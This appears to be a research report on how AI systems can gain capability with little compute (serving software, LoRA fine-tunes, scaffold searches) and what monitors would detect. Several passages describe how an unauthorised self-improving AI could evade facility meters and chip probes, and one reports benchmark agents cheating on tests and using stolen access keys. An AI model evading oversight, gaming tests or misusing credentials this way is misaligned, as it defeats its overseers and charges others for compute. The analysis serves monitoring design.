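Suppose 1,000 H100s, drawing about 1.4 megawatts, run 10,000 copies of a model around the clock. Each copy produces 50 tokens a second, for a total of 500,000. One of the copies then writes serving software that is twice as efficient, and each of the 10,000 copies now produces 100 tokens a second.

The effect on power depends on the source of the gain. If the new software halves the operations needed for each token, the chips perform as many operations per second as before and draw the same power. If it instead cuts the time chips spend waiting for memory, they perform twice as many operations per second, and utilisation rises from 10% to 20%. An H100 running at its full 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, so the extra 10¹⁴ operations a second add roughly 70 watts per chip. With cooling, the fleet draws 76 kilowatts more,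 an increase of about 5%.

| Fleet | Copies | Tokens per second | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 10,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
| Software twice as efficient | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 to 1.5 MW |
| Old software, twice the copies | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2.8 MW |

This is a calculation, not a measurement, and OpenAI published no power figures with its gains. Software that fills idle time is an exception. If the chips had been idle for half the day and better scheduling kept them busy, power use would rise noticeably. Power use would fall if the copies had only a fixed amount of work to do, because they would finish sooner.

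### Who would notice

If the AI company with a large fleet moved 100,000 chips, enough to run a million copies of its research agents, from customers to those agents, even the rental records would look much the same. Only the company's own logs would record who sent the requests.

A state bound by a limit on training could openly run copies of its AI models. A site the size of Horinger could run about 810,000 copies, and an inspector with a probe on every chip would see only permitted inference.

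Faster software matters most to an AI system improving itself without authorisation, because acquiring chips is the step most likely to expose it. Doubling the efficiency of the software on 1,000 stolen H100s has the same effect as adding another 1,000, without a new rental contract or building. To do this, the system needs its own weights and control of the machines, so it can't replace the serving software if it reaches its model through a hosting company.

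An inspector who judges a site harmless because it has few chips would have to revise that judgement regularly. Epoch AI estimates that a unit of nominal compute did about three-quarters more agent work in late 2026 than a year earlier, although newer chips may explain part of the increase. At that rate, a site held to 1,000 chips would do the work of about 1,750 after one year and 3,100 after two.

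## Small fine-tunes

A small fine-tune changes the model's weights, unlike longer reasoning or faster software, so the improvement lasts after training ends. Most published runs take between a few minutes on one chip and a day or so on a single server.

### How an adapter changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects questions with good answers, and the training software adjusts the weights so that each token of those answers becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own scored attempts. Either method can adjust every weight, but developers often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead.

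Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling constant. Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries. For an adapter of rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many as W. The product BA is the same size as W and can change every entry, but each column of the change must be a combination of the 16 columns of B. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

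The saving in arithmetic is modest. Full fine-tuning does three equal amounts of work for each matrix: it multiplies the input by W, passes the error back through W, and works out how each entry of W should change. An adapter avoids nearly all of the third. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by an AI company, therefore puts the compute at slightly more than two-thirds of full fine-tuning, less than the 85% assumed in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*

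Memory matters more for how many chips fine-tuning needs. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, because the software stores several extra numbers in memory for every weight it changes. Adapter training needs only slightly more chips than running the model, so almost anyone who can run a model can also fine-tune it this way.

Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. Adapters did as well on small and medium datasets if they covered all of the model's layers, but fell behind when the data contained more information than they could hold. As a rough estimate, each token of text carries one bit of information and each trained parameter stores two bits. By that estimate, a dataset of 10 million tokens needs at most 5 million trained parameters. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million, so rank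 2 would be enough.

Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because each attempt yields only about one bit of information, namely whether it succeeded. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school maths problems from 76% to 91%. The starting score may be too low, since another comparison in the same paper gives the model 88% before this training. Across six maths benchmarks, training 13 parameters still achieved about two-thirds of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion.

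Training a small adapter doesn't necessarily take little compute. In the grade-school run, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three rounds, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Two models with equal scores can still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning make changes to the weights that are structured very differently.

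### What a few chip-hours buy

In the best-known small run, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 8 right to 15. It reached 17 when the software made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop.

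The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Training on a thousand questions picked at random from the same pool gave only 11 right answers, compared with 15 for the chosen thousand. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 gave 16, but took 56 times as much compute as training on the chosen thousand. The 26-minute training time excludes data preparation. A Google Gemini model had to write reasoning for all 59,000 questions, and two Qwen models attempted most of them so that the researchers could discard the easy ones.

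By 2026 the cheapest runs were much smaller. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, ReasonMaxxer, that used tens of problems and a few minutes of training on a single chip. Before training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the method keeps only the problems it solves some of the time. The method then finds the points where the model was unsure which token to write next, and trains it at those points towards the choices that led to correct answers. On six maths benchmarks, the resulting models matched or beat published versions of the same models that had gone through full reinforcement learning, at roughly a thousandth of the training cost. Those were open models from research groups, so the result doesn't show that a frontier company could make the same saving.

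Ordinary runs take more. *PriFT* (2026) reports about 8 chip-hours for supervised maths training of a 7-billion-parameter model. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) reports about 100 chip-hours to train an adapter on a model of that size, including the tests afterwards, and about 200 for a reinforcement-learning run of 200 steps. The table counts an H200 as an H100 because they have the same peak speed.

| Run | H100-hours | One way to run it | Power |
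|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonMaxxer | Under 1 | 1 chip for some minutes | 1.4 kW |
| s1, 1,000 examples | 7 | 16 chips for 26 minutes | 22 kW |
| PriFT, 7 billion parameters | 8 | 4 chips for 2 hours | 6 kW |
| PEFT-Arena adapter, with tests | 100 | 8 chips for 12.5 hours | 11 kW |
| PEFT-Arena reinforcement learning | 200 | 8 chips for 25 hours | 11 kW |
| s1, all 59,000 examples | 394 | 16 chips for 25 hours | 22 kW |

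### Training data from the model itself

The Gemini model that wrote the reasoning for s1 was stronger than the model that learned from it. An AI system improving itself may have no stronger model to learn from, so it matters whether a model can produce its own training data. ReasonMaxxer trains a model on data that the model itself produced. SEAL, a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a model rewrite new information as training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and rewards the rewrites that improve its later answers.

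A more recent method, LEAF, aims to reduce the effort that independent attempts waste on repeated mistakes. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that on one set of programming problems, 77% of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's failed attempts gave exactly the same wrong output as an earlier failure. LEAF shows the model its previous answer, whether it was right, and any error messages, then asks for a correction. After 20 rounds, the software trains an adapter so that the model without this information imitates the model with it.

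The Qwen model's average score on unseen problems in maths, programming and science rose from 59.4% to 64.7%. The three training runs, one for each subject, took a total of 3.7 hours on one H200, including all the attempts. They used 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 20%, between the 10% assumed earlier for inference and the 40% assumed for training.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on its own correct answers, rewritten as clean solutions, and its maths score fell from 84% to 77%. Training on correct data can therefore make a model worse, and a system that fine-tunes itself without testing the result could easily do this to itself.

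All of these methods also need a way to score results. LEAF used known answers for maths, test programs for code and another language model as a judge for science. LEAF tested each adapter on the kind of problem it was trained on, so the five-point gain is weak evidence about the model's general ability.

### Bringing out an ability or adding one

A small fine-tune may raise a model's score by teaching it something new or by helping it make better use of what it already knew. Evidence from small reasoning runs mostly points to better use. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model acquired the ability to reason during pretraining and that their thousand examples merely activated it.

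Akgül and colleagues tested a similar idea. They compared three models with four versions of those models trained further with reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, each trained version's most likely next token differed from the original model's at only 1–4% of positions, and it was almost always among the original's five most likely. When they substituted those tokens as the original model generated text, its accuracy exactly matched the trained version's. Random substitutions didn't help. Researchers still disagree about whether much larger reinforcement-learning runs can go beyond the original model's abilities.

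In this kind of training, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because the scores are all the same and the training software has no better attempt to favour. ReasonMaxxer discards such problems at the start.

Adding an ability takes more compute because the fine-tuning data has to supply information the model lacks. Suppose a developer wants a 70-billion-parameter model to learn a billion tokens of specialist text that was missing from its pretraining. One pass takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 290 H100-hours, and by the rule of two bits per number, the adapter would need up to 500 million trained numbers. The model might need many passes to retain the material. Ten passes would take 2,900 H100-hours, or about two days on 64 chips. That is about a thousand times the 3 H100-hours of the small fine-tune in the first section, but still less than 1/200,000 of the compute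 for a frontier run.

When a small fine-tune is meant to teach a model new facts, the text is likely to be harder to get than the compute. New skills are harder to teach than facts, because somebody has to demonstrate them or build a reliable way to score them. An AI system working alone can bring out its hidden abilities with data it writes itself, but to add new ones it needs outside text, a stronger model or feedback from the world.

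One way to tell whether a fine-tune taught a new ability or brought out an existing one is to give the original model a few worked examples in its prompt, or to let it make hundreds of attempts. If it succeeds some of the time, the fine-tune probably brought out an existing ability. Anyone estimating how fast a system is improving should run this check first, since a large jump in score may be mostly a change in how reliably the model answers.

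### How well AI agents do the fine-tuning

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of whether AI agents can do this work. Each agent got an untuned model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one benchmark to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on one H100, but no training data or starter code. Across four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent in March 2026 averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untuned models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had tuned.

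In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Gemma model's Python programming. It found a dataset online, wrote the training program and began training on 203,000 examples, but the job timed out after nearly six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file, and trained a final version on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37% in a little over nine hours. Running Claude cost $4.62, about the price of two H100-hours, so most of the compute went into the fine-tuning.

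Scores have since risen quickly. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system of several cooperating agents, built on the open model GLM-5.2. In an ordinary coding agent, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7%. In eight months, the best agents doubled the share they closed of the gap between the untuned models and the developers' models, from 36% to 72%.

| Benchmark | Untuned | Untuned, with examples in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' version |
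|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 20.4 | 45.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Python programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
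| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Part of this gain comes from bringing out abilities the models already have. Without any training, a few examples in the prompt raise the average to 18.1%, an increase a third as large as TrainExplorer's. The science benchmark is multiple choice, and guessing would score 25%. The untuned models score 8.5%, largely because they don't answer in the required form. TrainExplorer's 31.8% is about seven points better than guessing.

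Agents clearly beat the developers on function calling, which requires a model to write a request to another program in an exact format. But each agent tuned a separate model for every benchmark, while the developers had to make one model that was good at everything. The developers also used far more compute. Rank and colleagues cite thousands of chip-hours for a full tuning process, compared with ten for each agent.

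Agents seem to be held back more by poor research habits than by compute. *TrainExplorer* reports that an ordinary agent changed its overall strategy in only 9.5% of cases, which fits the earlier finding that agents given more tokens mostly refine their first idea. TrainExplorer improves the scaffold in two ways. Its agents choose from methods in a library of more than 300 papers, and they change one part of the training at a time. These agents switched strategy in 37.5% of cases.

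Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the developers' tuned model and submitting it as their own, or using access keys they found to generate training data with other AI services without permission. The benchmark gave agents caught cheating the untuned model's score. Outside a benchmark, the use of stolen keys would matter more, because the compute for generating the data would run on someone else's chips and be charged to someone else's account.

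These results fall short of a frontier model improving itself, because the agents were far more capable than the models they tuned, none of which had more than 4 billion parameters. No comparable public test has agents tune models as strong as themselves.

### What a monitor would see

A facility meter would almost certainly miss all the runs described here. In the data centre that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, each permitted small job was equivalent to about 900 H100s at a 100-megawatt site, whereas s1 used only 16 H100s.

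Fine-tuning a frontier model takes more chips. The 10-trillion-parameter model described earlier, with 1.2 trillion parameters active, would need a little over 128 H100s. These would draw about 180 kilowatts, only 0.2% of the power of a 100-megawatt site. Training an adapter on 10 million tokens would take about 15 minutes, and chips already running the model could do this training between other jobs.

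Monitoring on the chip has a much better chance of detecting small fine-tunes. Rahman and Tajdari found that their classifier was about as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty, and even a three-minute run contains 36 five-second windows. But only 42 of their 867 training runs trained adapters, so the classifier's overall accuracy of 98.2% is weak evidence of how well it detects adapter training.

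When a model generates its own training data, a smaller part of the job is recognisable as training. In the three LEAF runs, the model made about 27,600 attempts at its training problems, and the updates used about 7,700 answers. As in larger reinforcement-learning runs, an operator could run the attempts on other chips, so that only the updates would register as training.

At an AI company with a large fleet, even a correct alarm would mean little, because staff and customers run small fine-tunes all the time. A state bound by a limit on training would not need to hide a small fine-tune. One that used 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would be less than 1/200,000 of even the strict 10²⁴ FLOP limit proposed by MIRI's governance team, so it would be legal unless the agreement had separate rules for modified models.

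An alarm would be most useful against an AI system improving itself without authorisation, since training on chips that are supposed to be serving users is a clear warning sign. The system would need either access to its own weights or a host that sells fine-tuning as a service, which would have a record of the job. With 1,000 H100s, it could do more than 3,000 runs the size of s1 in a day. It could also spread the results easily, because a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model is only about 6 megabytes at two bytes per number, and a server already running the model can load it alongside many other adapters without any new chips.

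## Better prompts, tools and scaffolds

An agent that improves its scaffold edits text and code and does no training, whereas a small fine-tune includes at least some training for a probe to detect. Nearly all of the agent's compute goes into running the model as usual.

Most methods for improving a scaffold follow the same loop:

1. Run the agent on a set of tasks and record its reasoning, actions and errors.
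2. Show the record of failures to a language model, often the same one that made them.
3. Have that model propose a change to a prompt, a tool, the agent's memory or its control program.
4. Test the changed agent.
5. Keep the change if it helps, and repeat.

The idea of a program that improves itself is older than language models. In their survey, Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify and test its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to throw out the bad ones. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove that a new editing tool will help a language model, so current systems test their changes instead.

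### Rewriting the prompt

The prompt is the simplest thing to change. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes the standard method, which starts with a short prompt and runs the agent on three tasks. A language model then reads the agent's reasoning, tool calls, scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and writes a new prompt. If the agent does better on the same three tasks with the new prompt, GEPA tests that prompt on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.

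GEPA picks the next prompt to modify from those in this pool that have the top score on at least one validation task, so a prompt that is mediocre overall can still contribute if it solves an unusual problem. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always modified the prompt with the best average.

One of the agents answers questions that need several searches. Its original prompt told the model only to write a search query from the question and a summary of what the first search had found. GEPA's version is about a page long. It tells the model to look for what the first search missed and gives examples, such as searching for a whole region when the question asks about the region but the first document covers only one parish. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the agent's score rose from 38% to 69%.

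Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The reinforcement-learning runs used 24,000 attempts per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several searches | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
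| Finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Protecting private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition maths | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed maths | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA improved scores by 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for reinforcement learning, and used about a sixth as many attempts. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from the benchmark on following precise instructions, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. But that prompt scored only 1.7 points higher than the original, and reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse there, so six times fewer is a fairer summary.

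The comparison may also slightly understate what reinforcement learning can do, because those runs trained a small adapter and stopped at 24,000 attempts, while other projects have used hundreds of thousands. However, full fine-tuning on one task showed a similar gap. Reinforcement learning clearly did better on competition maths, perhaps because it is hard to write instructions that make a model better at maths.

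GEPA averaged 3,936 attempts on an 8-billion-parameter model. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that comes to 6.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 2 H100-hours at 10% utilisation. The reinforcement-learning run would take about 19 H100-hours, including the weight updates. Agrawal and colleagues paid $86 for all six GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 mini.

GEPA used most of its attempts to validate new prompts and decide which to keep. It needed only 79 to 737 attempts at training tasks to find its best prompt for each benchmark.

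The prompts also work on other models. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points without further search, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini.

### Tools and memory an agent writes for itself

A prompt can tell a model what to do, but the model may lack a good way to do it. An agent that can write code can build its own tools and save them as files for later versions to use.

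In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) started with an agent that could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which was slow and used many tokens. The agent soon wrote itself an editor that changes selected lines. In its ninth round it added a tool that analyses the structure of Python code to find where a function is defined.

These tools are often mundane. In another system, the agent's command-line tool timed out when a program printed a lot of text, and it didn't report whether a command had failed. One modified copy of the agent fixed the timeouts, another fixed the error reporting, and a later version combined the two fixes. In a test, that version returned all 100,000 lines of output and the correct error code. These fixes don't make the model smarter, but an agent that can't tell when its command has failed will waste a lot of reasoning.

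A good tool can also replace inference. The same system originally used a language model to work out how to run each project's tests. It then wrote a short program that scans the files and builds the command, so this step no longer takes any chip time.

Memory improves in much the same way. The simplest kind is a text file that the agent reads at the start of each task. GEPA's prompts partly serve this purpose, because GEPA instructs the model to record specialised facts that the agent may not have access to later. An agent can also store records of its attempts. One self-rewriting agent learned to make several attempts at a problem, using a record of the earlier attempts in each new one.

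### Agents that rewrite their own code

If an agent's prompts, tools and control program are all files in one code repository, improving the agent is an ordinary programming task. A coding agent can then improve itself this way, and the improved version may be better at making the next round of changes.

Robeyns and colleagues built one of the first systems to do this in full. After each round, their program ran the new agent on a set of benchmarks and rated it, with half the rating based on its score and a quarter each on cost and speed. The highest-rated agent so far then read the results and modified the code. The agents ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

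One benchmark was 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent must fix the code so that hidden tests pass. The agent's score rose from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds, at a total cost of about $7,000.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same base model but kept an archive of every agent that could still edit code. Any of them could become the parent of the next version, but those with high scores and few offspring were more likely to. OpenAI's o1 read the parent's failures and suggested one improvement, which the parent then made to its own code. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%.

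The archive was important. When the program always modified the latest agent, the score reached only 23%, because one bad change could harm every later version. Always modifying the best agent gave 39.7%. In another comparison, the original agent made all the changes, so gains in coding skill could not help produce further improvements, and the score reached 39%. This comparison is some of the best evidence that an agent's improvements help it make further ones, although it comes from single runs.

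Current systems try to get more out of each change. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM) that earlier systems based each change on a single failed attempt. MGM can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks to find a weakness common to both, or compare two agents on the same task so that the one that failed can learn from the one that succeeded. These comparisons reuse old records and need no extra tests.

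MGM's base model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. With 24 changes and 200 test attempts, MGM raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%. On 60 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), an earlier system that chooses which agents to modify by how well their descendants perform, reached 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 77.9% on Polyglot under the same limits. MGM's Polyglot score was 79.7% without the comparison between tasks and 74.6% without the comparison between agents.

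The most recent of these systems, ELITE, does not test agents on tasks during the search. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model reads the agent's code and suggests seven different improvements, and ELITE makes each one in a separate copy of the agent. The model then reads all the copies, decides which changes are compatible, and writes one new version that combines them. Automatic checks confirm only that the new version starts, uses its tools properly and stays within its permitted files.

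On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, ELITE raised the score of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 60.0% to 85.6% in ten rounds. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a better starting point, an established open-source scaffold, it raised the score from 71.7% to 83.3%.

| System | Base model | Benchmark | Before | After | Rounds or changes | Cost or time |
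|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% | 15 | About $7,000 |
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20% | 50% | 80 | About 2 weeks |
| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% | 24 | 96 hours on 8 H100s |
| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% | 24 | 40 hours on 8 H100s |
| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 85.6% | 10 | 4.9 hours, $8 |

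The rows use different tasks and starting agents, so they don't show which system is best.

### The compute for one experiment

Of these systems, MGM's compute is the easiest to express as a number of chips, because Liu and colleagues ran the model on their own server. The SWE-bench run took 96.11 hours on eight H100s, or 769 H100-hours if it kept all eight reserved throughout. At the rated 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the average power was at most 11 kilowatts, and the run used about 1,060 kilowatt-hours. The Polyglot run took 321 H100-hours at the same power.

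The 10²⁷ FLOP training run takes roughly 900,000 times as many H100-hours as the longer MGM run and draws about 36,000 times as much power.

Even 769 H100-hours probably overstates the computation needed. If each of the 224 test attempts and changes used 3 million tokens, in line with the token counts for DGM and HGM below, the computation would take only about 11 H100-hours at 10% utilisation. This estimate leaves out the extra computation that long texts require, but the chips must still have been idle much of the time while a few agents ran programs and tests. An operator who shared the server with other work could use far fewer H100-hours.

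Ren and colleagues ran DGM, HGM and ELITE with the same starting agent and model, and their results show how much of the compute goes into testing.

| | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test attempts during the search | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Attempted changes to the agent | 25 | 59 | 80 |
| Tokens | 2.9 billion | 2.1 billion | 80 million |
| Time | 43 hours | 16 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Cost | $45 | $30 | $8 |
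| SWE-bench Pro (60.0% before) | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (64.0% before) | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot (64.0% before) | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |

The paper's hourly rates give the number of changes. ELITE used about a million tokens per change. If the other systems used as many tokens per change, testing accounted for 99% of DGM's tokens and 97% of HGM's.

Testing accounted for about 94% of DGM's costs and 80% of HGM's. Its share of costs is lower than its share of tokens because each testing token was much cheaper, probably due to discounts for text that agents reread. Price is likely a better guide to compute here than token count, so removing the tests cuts compute by a factor of perhaps four to six, rather than the 26 to 36 calculated from token counts. The time saved is less informative because the systems ran different numbers of jobs in parallel.

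With a model of 100 billion active parameters, 2.9 billion tokens would take up to 1,600 H100-hours and 80 million about 45.

Without tests, nobody knows during the search whether the agent is getting better. In one ELITE run, the score fell after two of the five accepted updates, and one of the seven copies in an early round solved only 3.3% of the tasks because of a flaw that passed the automatic checks. Those checks are still essential, because without them the average score over the three benchmarks fell from 62.7% at the start to 52.0% at the end.

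A developer would also want to test the final agent before relying on it. Running it once on 60 tasks, at DGM's rate of about 3.5 million tokens per attempt, would take more than 200 million tokens, over twice as many as ELITE's entire search used.

### How far to trust the scores

The bottom rows of the table above give good reason to be wary of gains on a benchmark that a method used for testing. DGM and HGM gained 27 and 28 points on SWE-bench Pro, which they used for testing, and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. ELITE had no access to the scores, and it improved on all three. When Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to test its seven copies and keep the best, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7% and its other two scores fell. They ran that variant only once, but the result is consistent with the others.

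Part of the measured improvement is luck. On 60 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 80% will often score five points higher or lower by chance. A search that tests many agents and keeps the top scorer tends to pick a lucky one, and if it reports that agent's score on the same tasks, the luck counts as improvement. In the run by Robeyns and colleagues, the score on 50 tasks fell from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14. MGM's lead over HGM on SWE-bench Verified was three tasks out of 60.

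Some changes reliably raise a benchmark score because they suit that benchmark's tasks. For example, the tool that finds functions in Python code was useful partly because the test projects were mostly in Python.

In other experiments, gains did carry over. Zhang and colleagues tested the agent that DGM had developed on SWE-bench on a second benchmark, Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. MGM's agent scored 93.3% on the full set of 225 Polyglot tasks, the same as on the 60 tasks used in its search. It also improved on SWE-bench Pro, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while HGM's agent fell to 13.3%.

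Results on other models are mixed too. DGM's SWE-bench agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the agent it developed for Polyglot, using o3-mini, raised the two Claude models on that benchmark by just over one point. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, though the second seems to be weak evidence.

A low starting score can also make a gain look bigger than it is. Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a very basic agent, and the best DGM agent ended up about level with the best open-source agents people had built by then, so much of its gain came from catching up with known methods. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse and showed how easily a poor prompt can hide a model's ability. Adding a few irrelevant facts to the prompt, such as that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition maths from 76% to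 10%. The model could still do the maths, but in most cases it copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

Improving the scaffold may help little where the model already works well by itself. Robeyns and colleagues saw little improvement when they repeated their experiment on competition maths and graduate-level science. The starting agent averaged 76%, while o3-mini, the model it used for reasoning, scored 83% without a scaffold.

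An agent that rewrites its own code might also game its score, since changing a test can be easier than passing it. In the experiment by Robeyns and colleagues, the agent could edit the code for two of the benchmarks. In DGM, the model that suggested improvements saw the hidden tests for tasks the agent had failed. The agent didn't see them, and the instructions asked for general improvements, but information about the tests could still influence the design. Later systems are stricter. MGM withheld the hidden tests during the search, and ELITE told the agent not to touch test files and rejected one copy that edited files outside its permitted area.

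The most useful check on a sudden gain is to run the old and new agents on kinds of tasks that the search never used. In the ELITE comparison, DGM's gain was 8.2 points when averaged over all three benchmarks, instead of 26.7.

### What a monitor would see

Like the agent search in the earlier examples, these experiments would register as ordinary inference on a probe and be indistinguishable from the background at a facility meter. Running a very large number of tests at once might still be mistaken for training, but a search without tests avoids that risk.

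In most of these experiments, the researchers paid Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek to run the models, so the computation took place in another company's data centre. The bills would hardly have stood out there. One was $45 over two days, and even the $7,000 run cost only as much as about 3,500 H100-hours at $2 each.

The search for a better scaffold can also run at a different site from the agents that benefit. Liu and colleagues gave the scaffold that MGM had developed with the small Qwen model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 45% to 75%. Only a set of code files has to be transferred. Someone could therefore search for weeks on a few unmonitored chips, then copy the result to a large monitored site, where the agents would become more capable without any new job starting.

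Changes to prompts, tools and scaffolds are part of everyday software development at an AI company with a large fleet, and engineers make many of them without any automated search. A state bound by a limit on training could do this work openly. The eight-chip server that ran MGM is a ten-thousandth the size of a site like Horinger.

An AI system improving itself without authorisation has the most to gain from this route, because it works even if the system can't access its own weights. The system needs only a hosted model, somewhere to run ordinary programs and a few dollars. If the company that deployed the system controls its scaffold, the system can write a new one elsewhere and call the same model from there. With a thousand H100s of its own, it could run 125 searches the size of MGM's at once and finish them all in four days.

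## How far a system can improve without a large training run

An AI system with a thousand H100s can run scaffold searches and small fine-tunes almost continuously, but it may run out of improvements. If gains from these low-compute methods soon level off, a monitor that detects large training runs will still catch most of the progress that matters. To judge whether they do, we need a way to compare those gains with the gains from a large training run.

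### Converting a gain into training compute

The compute-equivalent gain, which researchers also use for new training methods, makes this comparison possible. Davidson and colleagues applied it in 2023 to improvements made after training. If C is the compute that trained a model, and C′ is the compute needed to match the enhanced model's score without the enhancement, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

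The comparison assumes that both training runs use their compute as well as possible. Otherwise part of the gain might come from correcting a badly planned run.

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results rather than their own experiments, and those results often give only a lower limit. For example, Toolformer is a model of about 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 7 H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

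| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of training | Inference compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a set of programming problems | None | About 80 times |
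| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | 0.04% | Same |
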